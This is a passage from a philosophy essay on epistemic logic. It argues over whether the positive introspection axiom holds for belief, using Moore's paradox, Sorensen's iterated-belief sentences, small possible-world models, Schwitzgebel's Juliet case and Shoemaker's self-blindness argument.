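If this is the whole explanation, the absurdity supports neither axiom 4 nor 5c. But the explanation does not cover belief. Something still seems wrong with someone who silently believes that it is raining and that she does not believe it, though she has asserted nothing. Páez mentions that belief might have conditions of its own, similar to those of assertion. A defender of Moore's account would have to say what they are, and if one were that someone who believes something must not also believe that she doesn't believe it, that condition would be 5c again.

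Rieger's explanation does cover silent belief. The belief is bad because it is bound to be false, and KD alone is enough to prove that. But KD cannot prove that the believer could find this out. Ruth can reason that nobody who believes the Moore sentence is right about it. If she believes the sentence herself, she will conclude only that she does not believe it. She thinks this at world 1 of the two-world model, so she sees nothing wrong. To discover the mistake, she would have to notice that she does believe the sentence. Van Fraassen accordingly says that his robot would need to keep a record of its beliefs to avoid Moore's paradox.

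So we may need introspection again to explain why such a person is irrational and not merely mistaken. Rieger says she is irrational because logic guarantees her error, unlike the errors of someone misled by the evidence. That seems to me a good reason to call the belief defective, but a less obvious reason to blame the believer. Even if we do blame her, her fault is believing that she lacks a belief she has, which 5c already forbids. Rieger admits that his theorem does not cover the related sentence "It is raining but I do not believe that I believe it", because that sentence can be true even when the speaker believes it.

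## "It is raining but I do not believe that I believe it"

Roy Sorensen, in *Moore's Problem with Iterated Belief* (2000), pointed out that Moore's sentence still sounds absurd when the speaker adds another layer of belief. One of his examples is "God exists but I don't believe that I'm a theist". A theist is someone who believes that God exists, so the speaker is denying that she believes that she believes it. The weather version is "It is raining but I do not believe that I believe it", or p ∧ ¬BBp. Rieger agrees that believing this seems irrational in much the same way as believing the original, and he concedes that K5c, the weakest extension of KD that excludes Moore beliefs, allows it, while KD4 does not. Hintikka's defenders may therefore now have an example they lacked before, an absurd belief that positive introspection excludes and negative infallibility does not.

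### The contradiction in KD4

Van den Broek (2018), in *You Don't Believe This Is The Title*, derives the contradiction by using positive introspection twice.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B(p ∧ ¬BBp) | assumption |
| 2 | Bp | from 1, by necessitation and K |
| 3 | B¬BBp | from 1, by necessitation and K |
| 4 | BBp | from 2, by axiom 4 |
| 5 | BBBp | from 4, by axiom 4 |
| 6 | ¬B¬BBp | from 5, by axiom D |

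Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other. The same method works for longer sentences. If Bⁿp stands for p with n belief operators in front of it, Moore's sentence is p ∧ ¬B¹p and Sorensen's is p ∧ ¬B²p. Refuting belief in p ∧ ¬Bⁿp takes n applications of axiom 4.

The sentence itself can be true even in KD4. Williams (2007), in *Moore's Paradoxes and Iterated Belief*, imagines being in a sealed room with no way to find out about the weather. If it is raining, and he sensibly suspends judgement and does not believe that he believes it is raining, then p ∧ ¬BBp is true of him.

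A shorter argument also shows that nobody in KD4 can believe Sorensen's sentence. If whoever believes p believes that she believes it, then whoever lacks the second belief also lacks the first. So in KD4 Sorensen's sentence implies Moore's, and anyone who believed the longer sentence would also believe the shorter one, which nobody in KD4 can do. This explains why the two sound alike, but not why the longer one sounds milder. Williams finds it less absurd than Moore's, and Sorensen thought that the absurdity seems to fade as the sentence gets longer, but KD4 makes belief in all of these sentences equally impossible.

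Van den Broek counts Sorensen's sentence as a Moore sentence, which he defines as one that can be true but cannot be believed in any model suitable for representing belief. He takes these models to be those of KD45, so his classification presupposes axiom 4 and cannot support it. He also reports that Sorensen objected to Hintikka's use of positive introspection, so Sorensen is unlikely to have offered the sentence as an argument for the axiom.

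### A true belief in K5c

In the following model, Ruth believes Sorensen's sentence and is right.

| World | Raining | Accessible | Bp | BBp | p ∧ ¬BBp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 and 2 | true | false | true |
| 2 | yes | 3 | false | false | true |
| 3 | no | 3 | false | false | false |

K5c requires every world to have an accessible world from which nothing new is accessible. World 1 satisfies this because it is accessible from itself, and worlds 2 and 3 satisfy it because of world 3. At world 1 Ruth believes that it is raining, but she does not believe that she believes it, because she lacks the belief at world 2. Sorensen's sentence is true at both of the worlds she considers possible, so she believes it, and it is also true at world 1. Likewise, at world 1 of the earlier library model, Ruth correctly believes that the library is open and that she does not believe that she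 believes it.

In K5c, anyone who believes Sorensen's sentence is right about its second half. She believes that she does not believe that she believes it is raining, and by negative infallibility, this belief is true. Her belief in the whole sentence can therefore be false only if it is not raining. She is also a counterexample to positive introspection, since she believes that it is raining without believing that she believes it.

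Rieger defended K5c by arguing that anyone who believes a Moore sentence is certain to be wrong. That defence does not extend to Sorensen's sentence, because Ruth is not wrong about anything at world 1. If she is irrational there, it must be for some reason other than guaranteed error.

### Forbidding the belief at every length

If believing Sorensen's sentence is irrational, though, we can add an axiom to forbid it. Given K and necessitation, that axiom is Bp → ¬B¬BBp. Someone who believes p must not believe that she doesn't believe that she believes p, but the axiom doesn't require her to believe that she believes p. We can forbid the longer sentences by adding Bp → ¬B¬Bⁿp for every n. The next model satisfies all these axioms, but positive introspection still fails in it.

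| World | Raining | Accessible | Bp | BBp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 and 3 | true | false |
| 2 | yes | 2 | true | true |
| 3 | yes | 4 | false | false |
| 4 | no | 4 | false | false |

At world 1 Ruth believes that it is raining, because it is raining at worlds 2 and 3. She does not believe that she believes it, because at world 3 she considers only the dry world 4 possible. So Bp ∧ ¬BBp is true at world 1.

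Nobody in this model believes "q, but I do not believe that I believe … q", for any sentence q and any number of beliefs. From every world, Ruth can reach either world 2 or world 4 in one step, and each of these can access only itself. If q is true there, she believes q, believes that she believes it, and so on without end, so the conjunction is false. At every world, then, she considers at least one possibility in which the conjunction is false, and so she does not believe it. Since q can be any sentence, including one about her own beliefs, the model satisfies each axiom in general and not only for the sentence about rain.

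Sorensen's sentence is therefore true of Ruth at world 1, but she does not believe it. The new axioms allow her to lack a belief about her belief, but not to believe that she lacks it.

The case changes if she satisfies negative introspection. Suppose she believes p but does not believe that she believes it. By negative introspection, she believes that she lacks this second belief, so she believes Sorensen's sentence. If that is impossible, she must have the second belief, and positive introspection follows. Moore's original sentence is also enough, though the argument is longer. By 5c, someone who believes p does not believe that she doesn't believe it. By negative introspection, she believes this about herself. By necessitation, she also believes that if she did not believe p, she would believe that she did not. These two beliefs together imply that she believes p, so she believes that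 she believes it. (Rieger lists the logic with axioms 5 and 5c separately from KD45, but this proof shows that the two logics are the same.) Hintikka could not use this argument because he rejected negative introspection, but for those who accept it, the absurdity of Moore beliefs does support axiom 4.

A defender of KD4 could still object that KD4 replaces an endless list of prohibitions with one short axiom. But the list has a fairly simple meaning. Whoever believes p must leave it open that she believes p, that she believes that she believes it, and so on. Páez already accepts the first requirement, 5c. Axiom 4 is simpler to write down, but it requires her to have every belief in the series, whereas the absurd sentences give us a reason only to require that she not rule any of these beliefs out.

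Forbidding Sorensen's sentence does not by itself forbid Moore's either. In the earlier two-world model of the rain, each world can access only the other, so two steps always lead back to the start. BBp is therefore true exactly where p is true, and nobody believes "It is raining but I do not believe that I believe it". Yet at the dry world Ruth believes that it is raining and that she does not believe it. The prohibition on Sorensen's sentence must therefore supplement 5c rather than replace it.

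### "I believe it is raining, but I do not believe that I believe it"

Páez discusses a sentence that is easy to confuse with Sorensen's: "I believe it is raining but I do not believe that I believe it." Its formula, Bp ∧ ¬BBp, is the negation of positive introspection. It can be true in his system H*, but he proves that nobody can believe it of herself.

His proof uses Hintikka's model sets. Suppose a model set contains B(Bp ∧ ¬BBp). By Páez's condition on belief, at least one alternative to it also contains B(Bp ∧ ¬BBp). This alternative also contains what the agent believes, so it contains ¬BBp. Some further alternative must then contain ¬Bp. But because the first alternative contains B(Bp ∧ ¬BBp), the further one also contains Bp, which is a contradiction.

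This is the result Páez had already proved for Moore's sentence, with Bp in place of p. He uses it to answer an obvious objection to rejecting axiom 4, which is that it sounds absurd to say "I believe it is raining, but I do not believe that I believe it". He replies that the absurdity comes from the speaker's believing the sentence, not from its being false.

K5c thus rules out belief in Páez's sentence but allows belief in Sorensen's. In the three-world model, Ruth believes that it is raining but has no opinion about whether she believes it, so she does not believe the first half of Páez's sentence. If she came to believe that she believes it is raining, she could no longer believe Sorensen's sentence. She would be wrong in thinking that she did not believe that she believes it, and 5c rules out that mistake.

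This suggests an explanation of the absurdity that does not need axiom 4. Someone who considers whether it is raining, and whether she believes that she believes it, will usually notice that she believes it. Once she has noticed this, 5c is enough to rule out Sorensen's sentence. We find it hard to imagine accepting the sentence because we imagine someone who has noticed, but it does not follow that every rational believer must notice.

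### Sorensen's explanation and Williams's reply

Sorensen compared his sentence with a longer version of Moore's other form, "It is raining, and I believe that I believe that it is not raining". He held that such sentences are absurd at any length, while sentences of the form p ∧ ¬Bⁿp need not be absurd when n is large. His explanation relies on the principle that whoever believes that she believes something does believe it, BBp → Bp. If Ruth believes the longer sentence, she believes that it is raining. If the sentence is also true, then by the principle she believes that it is not raining. So she can be right only if her beliefs contradict each other. Applying the principle repeatedly gives the same result however many times "I believe that" is repeated. It doesn't give this result for "I do not believe that I believe it", because there the speaker denies having the belief to which the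 principle would apply.

*If You Believe You Believe, You Believe* (Baumann 2017) defends the principle in its title. Baumann argues that Ruth cannot think she believes it is raining without being aware of the question of whether it is. She must then accept that it is raining, reject it or leave it open, and he uses Moore's paradox to argue that she accepts it. He also holds, contrary to positive introspection, that one can believe something without believing that one does.

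Sorensen explains the absurdity by contradictory beliefs, but Williams objects that Moore's original sentence involves none. If someone believed it and it were true, she would both believe and not believe that it is raining. That is a contradiction in the description of her, not between two of her beliefs. Williams also rejects Sorensen's assumption that people believe all the consequences of their beliefs. Someone who believes that Singapore is a democracy may have no idea what a plutocracy is, and so may not believe that Singapore is either a democracy or a plutocracy. This second objection does not seriously damage Sorensen's argument, which needs only the assumption that someone who believes a conjunction believes its parts, and Williams accepts that. The first objection is more serious because it leaves Sorensen without one explanation that covers both of Moore's forms.

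K5c reproduces the difference between Sorensen's two kinds of sentence without the principle BBp → Bp. If Ruth believes that it is raining, then by 5c she believes it at some accessible world, at some world accessible from that one, and so on for any number of steps. Since her beliefs are consistent, at each of these worlds she considers it possible that it is raining. So she cannot believe that she believes that it is not raining, however many more times "she believes that" is repeated. K5c therefore excludes p ∧ Bⁿ¬p for every n, but excludes p ∧ ¬Bⁿp only when n is 1, an abrupt change where Sorensen described a gradual fading.

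Williams explains the difference between Moore's sentence and Sorensen's by distinguishing two faults. Someone who believes Moore's sentence has a belief that cannot be true, which is a serious failure of rationality, and she is also wrong about her own mind. Someone who believes Sorensen's sentence may be right about both the weather and herself, but if so she has failed to recognize one of her beliefs. Williams calls this a minor fault and allows that it may even be useful, as when a footballer plays better because he does not recognize his belief that his team will lose.

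The minor fault is a failure of positive introspection. So Williams treats the principle as a standard for introspection, not for rational belief, and he says that falling short of it does not seem irrational. Hintikka could not use this account to defend axiom 4, because he wanted to justify his principles without appealing to introspection.

### A thousand beliefs

Williams denies that the absurdity fades any further as the sentences get longer. He thinks we confuse two claims. One is that it is raining but the speaker has no thousandth-level belief about the rain, which is sensible because no human can think a thought that complicated. In the other, "I do not believe that I believe that I believe …" is written out in full. Anyone who believes the second claim must be able to think all of it, so she cannot excuse herself by saying that the belief she lacks is too complicated for her. According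 to Williams, she has the same minor fault as someone who believes Sorensen's sentence.

Williams also considers the suggestion that the longer sentences are nonsense. If "I believe that I believe … that it is raining" were nonsense with ten occurrences of "I believe", its negation would be nonsense too, and nobody could believe either. But "I think I'm an atheist" makes sense, and so does "I know for a fact that I think I'm an atheist". Williams asks anyone who thinks that longer sentences are meaningless to explain at what point they stop making sense.

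He is probably right that much of the apparent fading comes from our difficulty in following the sentences, but it is less clear that the fault stays the same. If a person believes it is raining but lacks the thousandth belief in the series, then somewhere in the series she has a belief without believing that she has it. The gap may come immediately after her belief about the rain, or after nine hundred and ninety-nine correct beliefs about her own mind. In the later case, even if she could think the next thought, it is hard to see why she ought to. Failing to recognize that she believes it is raining could affect what she says or does about the rain, but the later gap would hardly affect anything.

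If the fault does become less serious, KD4 is too strict, because it forbids all the sentences equally. One could instead add to K5c a prohibition on Sorensen's sentence and perhaps a few longer ones. If Williams is right that the fault never changes, a logic should treat sentences of every length from two upwards alike, but the four-world model shows that a logic can forbid them all without axiom 4.

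## Believers who seem not to believe that they believe

Páez's main argument against positive introspection uses the example of Mary, who believes that it is raining but does not believe that she believes it. Mary could not believe this description of herself, but another person, Bob, can give it without absurdity. Páez thinks the formula for her state, Bp ∧ ¬BBp, is plainly not a contradiction, and concludes that a logic with positive introspection as an axiom misrepresents belief.

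### Mary's second belief

Páez's argument starts from what makes sentences about belief true. Mary believes that it is raining if she is in a belief state with the content that it is raining. She believes that she believes it if she also has a second, concurrent belief about the first. The two states have different contents, so Mary can be in one without being in the other. For example, she may have looked out of the window and started thinking about umbrellas rather than about herself.

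This argument proves more than Páez wants. Suppose Mary also believes that if it is raining, the match is off, but has not put the two beliefs together. The belief that the match is off would be a third state, and it isn't absurd to say that she lacks it. Yet this is a contradiction in his own system H*, which contains axiom K. The argument also counts against negative infallibility, the axiom he puts in place of positive introspection. Bob may believe that his brother is guilty and also believe that he does not believe it. Most people would call this self-deception, not a contradiction. H* does make fewer false claims about actual people than KD4, since it is weaker. But Mary's case is no reason to reject positive introspection in particular while keeping axioms that other ordinary people violate.

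Hintikka's reply to Mary's case is that he called such descriptions indefensible, not impossible. Moisseva (2015), in *Epistemic Logic and Persuasion about Itself*, adds that, strictly, his logic describes statements that a believer or somebody else might make about her beliefs, not the mental states themselves. The question is then whether the description could still be true of Mary after she had thought everything through, not whether a second mental state accompanies her first.

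An example of Hintikka's that Moisseva quotes shows how mild Mary's failing is. The Laputans believe that the Ruritanians will attack them, and also that the Ruritanians will attack only if the Laputans do not expect it. If the second belief is true, the attack will not come, because the Laputans expect it. Once they think this through, they have to give up one of their beliefs, whereas Mary would only gain one by thinking things through. KD4 forbids both cases, but K5c forbids only the Laputans'. So the appeal to defensibility protects the axiom as a claim about ideal believers, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with what Mary already believes.

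A remark from Hintikka's later work suggests a stronger defence. As Moisseva reports it, he held that someone who claims to know something takes on commitments to other people, while someone who forms a belief answers only to herself. Scientists fall in between, because their beliefs must meet a scientific community's standards. Suppose Mary tells Bob that it is raining and he asks whether she believes it. "No" and "I have no idea" are both bad answers. If B stands for what a speaker has committed herself to, Mary must have a view about whether she believes what she says, and that view must not be that she doesn't. Given consistency, these two requirements together amount to positive introspection.

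This defence applies to actual people, since Mary's commitments do not depend on what she has considered. But commitment is not the same as belief. Moisseva points out that a liar takes on the same commitments as a sincere speaker. And someone who notices the rain and tells nobody believes that it is raining but has made no commitment to anyone.

### Beliefs without end

If Mary believes that she believes it is raining, positive introspection requires her also to believe that she believes that she believes it is raining, and so on without end. On Páez's picture, each of these beliefs is a separate mental state, and a finite mind seems unable to hold them all. Infinitism, the view that a justified belief needs an endless series of reasons, faces a similar objection, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* as the "finite mind objection".

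An infinite regress can be harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, a regress can give us reason to reject a theory by revealing another bad feature, such as a contradiction. Positive introspection leads to no contradiction, since the agent has every belief in the series in a model with one rainy world that is accessible from itself. The series would also be a serious problem if Mary needed each later belief in order to have the one before it, because she could then never begin. But the axiom implies only that she has the later beliefs if she has the first. Similarly, every whole number has a successor but does not depend on it for its existence.

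The remaining objection, that Mary has no room for infinitely many beliefs, applies equally to K5c. By necessitation she believes every theorem, and there are infinitely many theorems. If she believes that it is raining, she also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or snowing or hailing, and so on. The regress is therefore no reason to prefer K5c to KD4.

One way to make room for the further beliefs that positive introspection requires is to treat beliefs as dispositions. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, takes this view from Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tends to say so, to object when others deny it, to skate warily and to imagine accidents. She still has the belief when she is asleep. A single structure can account for many dispositions, so they don't each need separate room.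 The same structure in a glass explains why it would break if a hammer, a brick or a boot hit it. Similarly, whatever makes Mary ready to answer "yes" to "Is it raining?" may also make her ready to answer "yes" to "Do you believe that it is raining?"

This works for the first few beliefs in the series, but nobody can follow a question with a thousand occurrences of "you believe that". A defender may say that Mary would answer "yes" if she could follow it. Schwitzgebel allows excuses of this general kind. A man who believes that the ice is thin may not warn the other skaters because he cannot see them or would enjoy watching them fall in, and his silence does not count against his having the belief. But there must be limits, or we could save any claim about dispositions by excusing every exception. Mary would need a different brain to follow the question, and that seems well beyond what we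 can excuse. Treating beliefs as dispositions therefore makes the early beliefs easy for actual people to have, but only an ideal believer has the whole series.

Even the second belief needs some argument, because being ready to form a belief is not the same as having it. A person who can work out that 7 × 13 is 91 may not believe it until she has done the multiplication. Mary's case looks different, since she has nothing to work out. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing Your Own Beliefs*, argues that being disposed to ascribe a belief to oneself is part of having the belief. It is only one part, so it can be missing when the other dispositions are present. Schwitzgebel expects it to accompany the others when the belief is morally neutral, has a straightforward connection with behaviour, and shows itself mainly in what the person says or judges.

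A belief about the rain fits this description fairly well. If Schwitzgebel is right, Mary probably does believe that she believes it is raining, and Páez's description of her is false. But the description is not contradictory, because Mary could have lacked the disposition. This supports positive introspection as a good generalization about everyday beliefs, but not as an axiom, which would have to hold without exception.

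Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis offer another way out of the regress. Caie cites both for the view that the nature of belief makes models with accessible worlds suitable for actual believers. On this view, a believer's basic state is a state of the whole agent that leaves some worlds open and rules out others. When we ascribe particular beliefs to her, we describe parts of that one state, much as we can read endless distances off a single map. Mary therefore doesn't need a separate mental state for each belief in the series.

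This removes the regress for actual believers but does not establish the axiom. Ruth also has a single overall state in the library model, and that state does not settle whether she believes that the library is open. A defender of the axiom needs a further argument, such as Shoemaker's, to show that no actual believer is like her.

### A believer without the concept of belief

A dog that has chased a cat up a tree seems to believe that the cat is in the tree. A one-year-old who lifts a blanket to get at a toy seems to believe that the toy is under it. But neither seems to have any idea what a belief is, and it is hard to see how a creature without that idea could believe that it believes something. So if the dog and the child have beliefs at all, they apparently do not believe that they have them.

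Believers like the dog are harder cases than Mary. Bob can give Mary the second belief by asking her a question, but that won't work with the dog. Idealizing the dog's reasoning wouldn't help either, since a dog that drew every possible conclusion about cats and trees would still lack the concept of belief. To exclude the dog as a counterexample, a defender of the axiom has to restrict the logic to believers who have the concept or deny that the dog believes anything.

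In *Rational Animals* (1982), Donald Davidson argued that a creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and that it has this concept only if it has a language. He supported the first claim with an argument about surprise. Suppose someone believes there is a coin in her pocket, then checks and finds no coin. A creature without beliefs might be startled, but to be surprised she must notice that what she believes now differs from what she believed before. To notice this is to have a belief about a belief. Davidson held that nothing can have beliefs unless it can be surprised in this way about some things.

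If Davidson was right, dogs and infants are not counterexamples, even when the logic describes actual believers. But positive introspection does not follow, because someone who has the concept of belief need not apply it to each of her beliefs. His argument requires only that she sometimes be capable of surprise. Mary has the concept and can be surprised, so the argument does not rule her out as a counterexample.

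Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, finds that the argument fails however one understands "the concept of belief". If having the concept means understanding belief as a kind of mental state, it is hard to see why the child needs it to believe that the toy is under the blanket. In the section *Davidson's Master Argument*, Roskies suggests that Davidson may have meant something more modest, a concept of objectivity, which roughly requires the creature to grasp that things can be different from how it takes them to be.

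The modest version is a more plausible condition on belief, but it is less useful to a defender of positive introspection. A child who finds nothing under the blanket and looks elsewhere may have some grasp of the difference between how things are and how she took them to be. It does not follow that she can think of herself as believing anything. She could meet the modest condition, have beliefs, and still be a counterexample to positive introspection.

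Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words*, argues that we should read Davidson as a radical sceptic about whether creatures without language think, rather than as someone who denies that they do. Such a sceptic can say that the dog is not a proven counterexample to the axiom. But to assert the axiom of all actual believers, one must deny that creatures without language think.

Stalnaker and Lewis's approach allows a bolder reply, that the dog does believe that it believes the cat is in the tree. If believing something is just ruling out the worlds where it is false, the dog might rule out worlds where it lacks the belief without having a concept of belief. But nothing the dog does seems to depend on this. It stays by the tree because it has ruled out worlds where the cat is elsewhere, and it would stay whether or not it had also ruled out worlds where it doesn't believe the cat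 is there. A theorist who likes the axiom's simplicity may still ascribe the second belief, but doing so explains nothing about the dog.

### Juliet

Schwitzgebel's Juliet is a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet when she sees her new students on the first day of term, the black students never seem bright to her. A good comment from a black student surprises her more than one from a white student, and the bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, it takes more evidence to convince her that a black applicant is intelligent.

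Schwitzgebel allows that Juliet may know all this about herself and fight against it, for instance by interpreting her black students' comments especially generously. To use her case against positive introspection, we have to assume further that she does not know it and thinks she is free of prejudice. We cannot simply take this assumption from psychology. According to *Implicit Bias and the Unconscious*, people are typically unaware of where their implicit biases come from, but it does not follow that they are never conscious of the biases themselves.

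Let q be the prejudiced claim that white people are more intelligent. The unaware Juliet is a counterexample only if she believes q. Schwitzgebel compares his own answer to whether she does with four others, which he draws from Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler (who share one), David Hunter, Darrell Rowbottom and, more tentatively, Brie Gertler. None of them discusses this exact case, so the table follows his application of their views to Juliet.

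| What Juliet believes | Whose view | Positive introspection for q |
|---|---|---|
| Not q, because her considered judgements decide the matter | Zimmerman, Gendler | satisfied, since she does not believe q |
| q, because her conduct decides the matter | Hunter | violated |
| q in some situations and not-q in others | Rowbottom | violated in the classroom, if she still thinks herself unprejudiced there |
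| Both q and not-q | Gertler | violated, along with axiom D |
| Neither clearly q nor clearly not-q | Schwitzgebel | no clear violation |

On the second view, Juliet violates both positive introspection and negative infallibility. Mary has no opinion about whether she believes that it is raining, but the unaware Juliet wrongly believes that she does not believe q. Negative infallibility rules out this mistake, so she is a counterexample to K5c and Páez's H* as well as to KD4. Of the four logics, only KD allows her case. Anyone who cites her against positive introspection must therefore be ready to give up the weaker principle of negative infallibility too, and with it the usual explanation of why nobody can believe a Moore sentence.

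Treating beliefs as dispositions supported the axiom in Mary's case, but it counts against the axiom here. Suppose Juliet knew about her bias. She might cover the names on her students' essays before marking them, and she would not be offended if a colleague suggested that she was unfair. The unaware Juliet takes no precautions and resents the suggestion. If conduct decides what people believe, it also decides what they believe about their own beliefs, and the unaware Juliet's conduct counts against saying that she believes that she believes q.

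Zimmerman and Gendler can avoid the counterexample because they hold that belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls Juliet's automatic reactions "aliefs" instead. Schwitzgebel replies that automatic reactions are not so clearly separate from the responses to evidence. Someone who starts using a new car park soon walks towards it without thinking, so habits respond to evidence too. Juliet's considered judgement may owe as much to her liberal politics as to the research, and might change very slowly if the evidence changed. He also rejects Hunter's view, though he feels its appeal, because it leaves out what Juliet endorses on reflection and which side she takes in an argument.

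Schwitzgebel himself treats Juliet as an in-between case. A computer that crashes only after printing is neither simply stable nor simply unstable, and we describe it better by saying when it crashes. Similarly, we should describe how Juliet is disposed to think and act rather than insist on a "yes" or "no". Schwitzgebel would give up the assumption that every sentence is either true or false. For readers who want to keep it, he suggests counting "Juliet believes q" as false unless she determinately believes it. Then Bq is false and Bq → BBq is true, so she is not a counterexample.

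But this convention allows another kind of counterexample. Suppose a woman determinately believes that her marriage is over, and this shows in nearly everything she does. When a friend asks whether she believes it, she hesitates, and her other dispositions leave it equally unclear whether she believes that she does. Under the convention, "She believes that her marriage is over" is true and "She believes that she believes it" is false.

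Schwitzgebel admits that his case for the in-between view is partly practical. He fears that if we call Juliet's sincere judgement her belief, it will be too easy for people like her to think they are free of racism. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends the same emphasis on how people act in and react to the world. This practical concern is a reason to describe Juliet as an in-between case, but it is not evidence about her mind that a defender of positive introspection has overlooked.

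### Dividing the believer

We could also describe people like Juliet as having more than one body of belief. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* considers a similar character, Jo, who might have an unconscious biased belief that guides her unreflective behaviour and a conscious unbiased one that guides what she plans. In *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, Greco develops the general idea that a person can believe something for some purposes and not for others. He borrows an example from Jack Marley-Payne about a tennis player, Serena, who skilfully sets up a cross-court shot to wrong-foot her opponent but cannot explain what she is doing and may describe it wrongly. For the purpose of playing, she believes that the shot will work, but for the purpose of talking she does not.

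Greco writes about evidence, which he identifies with knowledge, but his argument suggests a defence of positive introspection for belief. He discusses a clock with a single hand that can point to any of sixty positions. A viewer can tell where it points only to within one position either way, so when it points to 53 her evidence is that it points somewhere from 52 to 54. She knows how good her eyesight is, so if she also knew what her evidence was, she could work out that the hand points to exactly 53, which she cannot tell by looking. It seems to follow that she does not know what her evidence is.

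Greco asks how this evidence shows itself. If it shows in what the viewer says or judges, she can find out what her evidence is by noticing what she says or judges, so the case as described is impossible. If it shows in where her finger lands when she reaches quickly for the hand of the clock, she may be unable to tell what her evidence is. But then she lacks evidence, for the purpose of talking, about the evidence she has for the purpose of reaching. Greco finds no case where someone lacks evidence, for one purpose, about her evidence for that same purpose.

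The corresponding claim about belief is that positive introspection holds within each fragment but not between fragments. Bₛp means that Ruth believes p for the purpose of speaking, and Bₐp means that she believes it for the purpose of acting. On this defence, Bₛp → BₛBₛp and Bₐp → BₐBₐp hold, but Bₐp → BₛBₐp can fail, as it does for Serena. The library model itself can be divided this way.

| World | Library | Accessible for speaking | Accessible for acting | Bₛp | Bₐp |
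|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | 1 and 2 | 1 | true | true |
| 2 | open | 2 | 2 and 3 | true | false |
| 3 | closed | 3 | 3 | false | false |

Combining the two lists of accessible worlds gives the original model. Each list is serial and transitive, so each fragment satisfies KD4. Suppose that Ruth believes something outright only if she believes it for both purposes. At world 1 she believes outright that the library is open. But world 2 is compatible with what she believes for speaking, and at world 2 she does not believe for acting that the library is open. So at world 1 she does not believe outright that she believes it outright. Positive introspection therefore fails for Ruth's outright beliefs, although it holds within each fragment.

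We could instead say that she believes something outright if she believes it for at least one purpose. Positive introspection then holds for the whole agent, because if she believes p for the purpose of acting, she also believes for that purpose that she does, and therefore that she believes p for at least one purpose. But she may believe p in one fragment and not-p in the other, which violates axiom D. K may fail too, as it does for Lewis's fragmented believer. So fragmentation can preserve positive introspection for actual people, but a logic of their outright beliefs will not be KD4.

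Lakemeyer et al. (2026) use indices differently, in a logic for agents with limited reasoning ability. They number levels of belief and want an agent who believes something at a low level to believe, at higher levels, that she believes it at the low level. For example, B₀p → B₅B₀p should be valid. This makes sense for levels of reasoning, because an agent who reasons further still has access to what she already worked out. Serena, when she speaks, has no such access to what guides her play.

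All this assumes that positive introspection holds within a fragment. For speaking, Greco's point gives some support, since people can notice what they say, though this doesn't mean that they form beliefs about it. For reaching and similar behaviour, he thinks it is hard to see what it would mean to lack evidence about one's own evidence. But it is equally hard to see what it would mean to have it, and if BₐBₐp has no clear meaning, Bₐp → BₐBₐp is not clearly true. The principle seems to fail where the second belief has a clear meaning in action, as with Juliet's precautions. The unaware Juliet acts on her prejudice but does not act as though she believed she had one.

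A defender could divide Juliet further by saying that marking essays and planning how to mark them are different purposes. Greco does allow finer divisions, even within speech. But if we may add one whenever the principle seems to fail, no behaviour could count against the principle. Norby objects in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, does not pick out anything psychological. Serena's case partly meets this objection, because her years of training explain why her play responds to things she cannot put into words. Defending positive introspection for Juliet in the same way would require a similar reason, independent of the principle, for separating how she marks from how she plans her marking.

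## A man who can learn his own beliefs only from his behaviour

A defender of positive introspection has to explain away the cases of Mary and Juliet, but Sydney Shoemaker offered a reason to accept something like the principle. He imagined George, who is as intelligent and rational as anyone else and knows what a belief is, but can discover his own beliefs only the way other people discover them, by observing what he says and does. Shoemaker called this condition *self-blindness* and argued, in papers from 1988 and 1994, that no rational person could have it.

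He was arguing against the theory that we know our own minds by an inner sense, much as we know our surroundings by sight. Byrne and Paul (2015) explain in *Shoemaker on self-blindness* that a blind man may reason as well as anyone, because he lacks only a mechanism for detecting what is around him. If we detected our beliefs by an inner sense, that sense could also fail and leave a person's reason intact, and he would then be like George. So if George is impossible, we do not detect our beliefs this way, and a belief is more closely tied to the belief that one has it than a tree is to the sight of it.

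### How George would talk

Shoemaker tries to show that George's rationality alone would make him talk and act like everybody else.

1. George understands what is wrong with saying "It is raining but I do not believe it". Someone who says that it is raining expresses a belief, so nobody could take the whole sentence to be both sincere and true.
2. Since he is rational, he avoids such sentences.
3. He sees that he should answer "Do you believe that it is raining?" in the same way as "Is it raining?"
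4. Continuing like this, he would do and say nothing that gave his condition away.
5. But if self-blind people would behave just like everyone else, we could not be sure that self-blindness is not the normal human condition.
6. That is absurd, so self-blindness is impossible.

George could even learn the less obvious uses of "I believe". Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, gives the example of someone who has lost his keys, has only a hunch about where they are, and says "I believe the keys are in my office" to avoid committing himself too firmly.

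The argument depends mostly on step 3. Fricke (2018), in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*, sets out how George might reach it from step 2. Suppose it is raining and the rain matters to what George is doing, so he should say that it is raining. He must never say "It is raining but I do not believe it", so he must not deny believing that it is raining. He concludes that he should agree that he believes it.

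The conclusion doesn't follow, because George can also avoid the denial by saying that he has no idea what he believes. The argument has the same gap as Hintikka's, since George has a reason not to deny the belief but no reason yet to ascribe it to himself.

Barnett's *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox* describes an argument, suggested by Declan Smithies, that would close the gap. It also sounds wrong to say "It will rain, but maybe I don't believe it will rain". If "maybe" means that the speaker's beliefs leave something open, this is Sorensen's sentence, p ∧ ¬BBp, which K5c allows a person to believe. But Smithies links lacking a belief with thinking "maybe not". So if a woman who believes that it will rain cannot rationally think that maybe she doesn't believe it, she cannot rationally lack the belief that she does, which makes positive introspection a requirement of rationality.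 The link is plausible for someone who is considering what she believes, but much less so for someone busy looking for her umbrella, who has no view about her own belief and is not thinking "maybe I don't believe it" either.

### Whether matching behaviour shows matching beliefs

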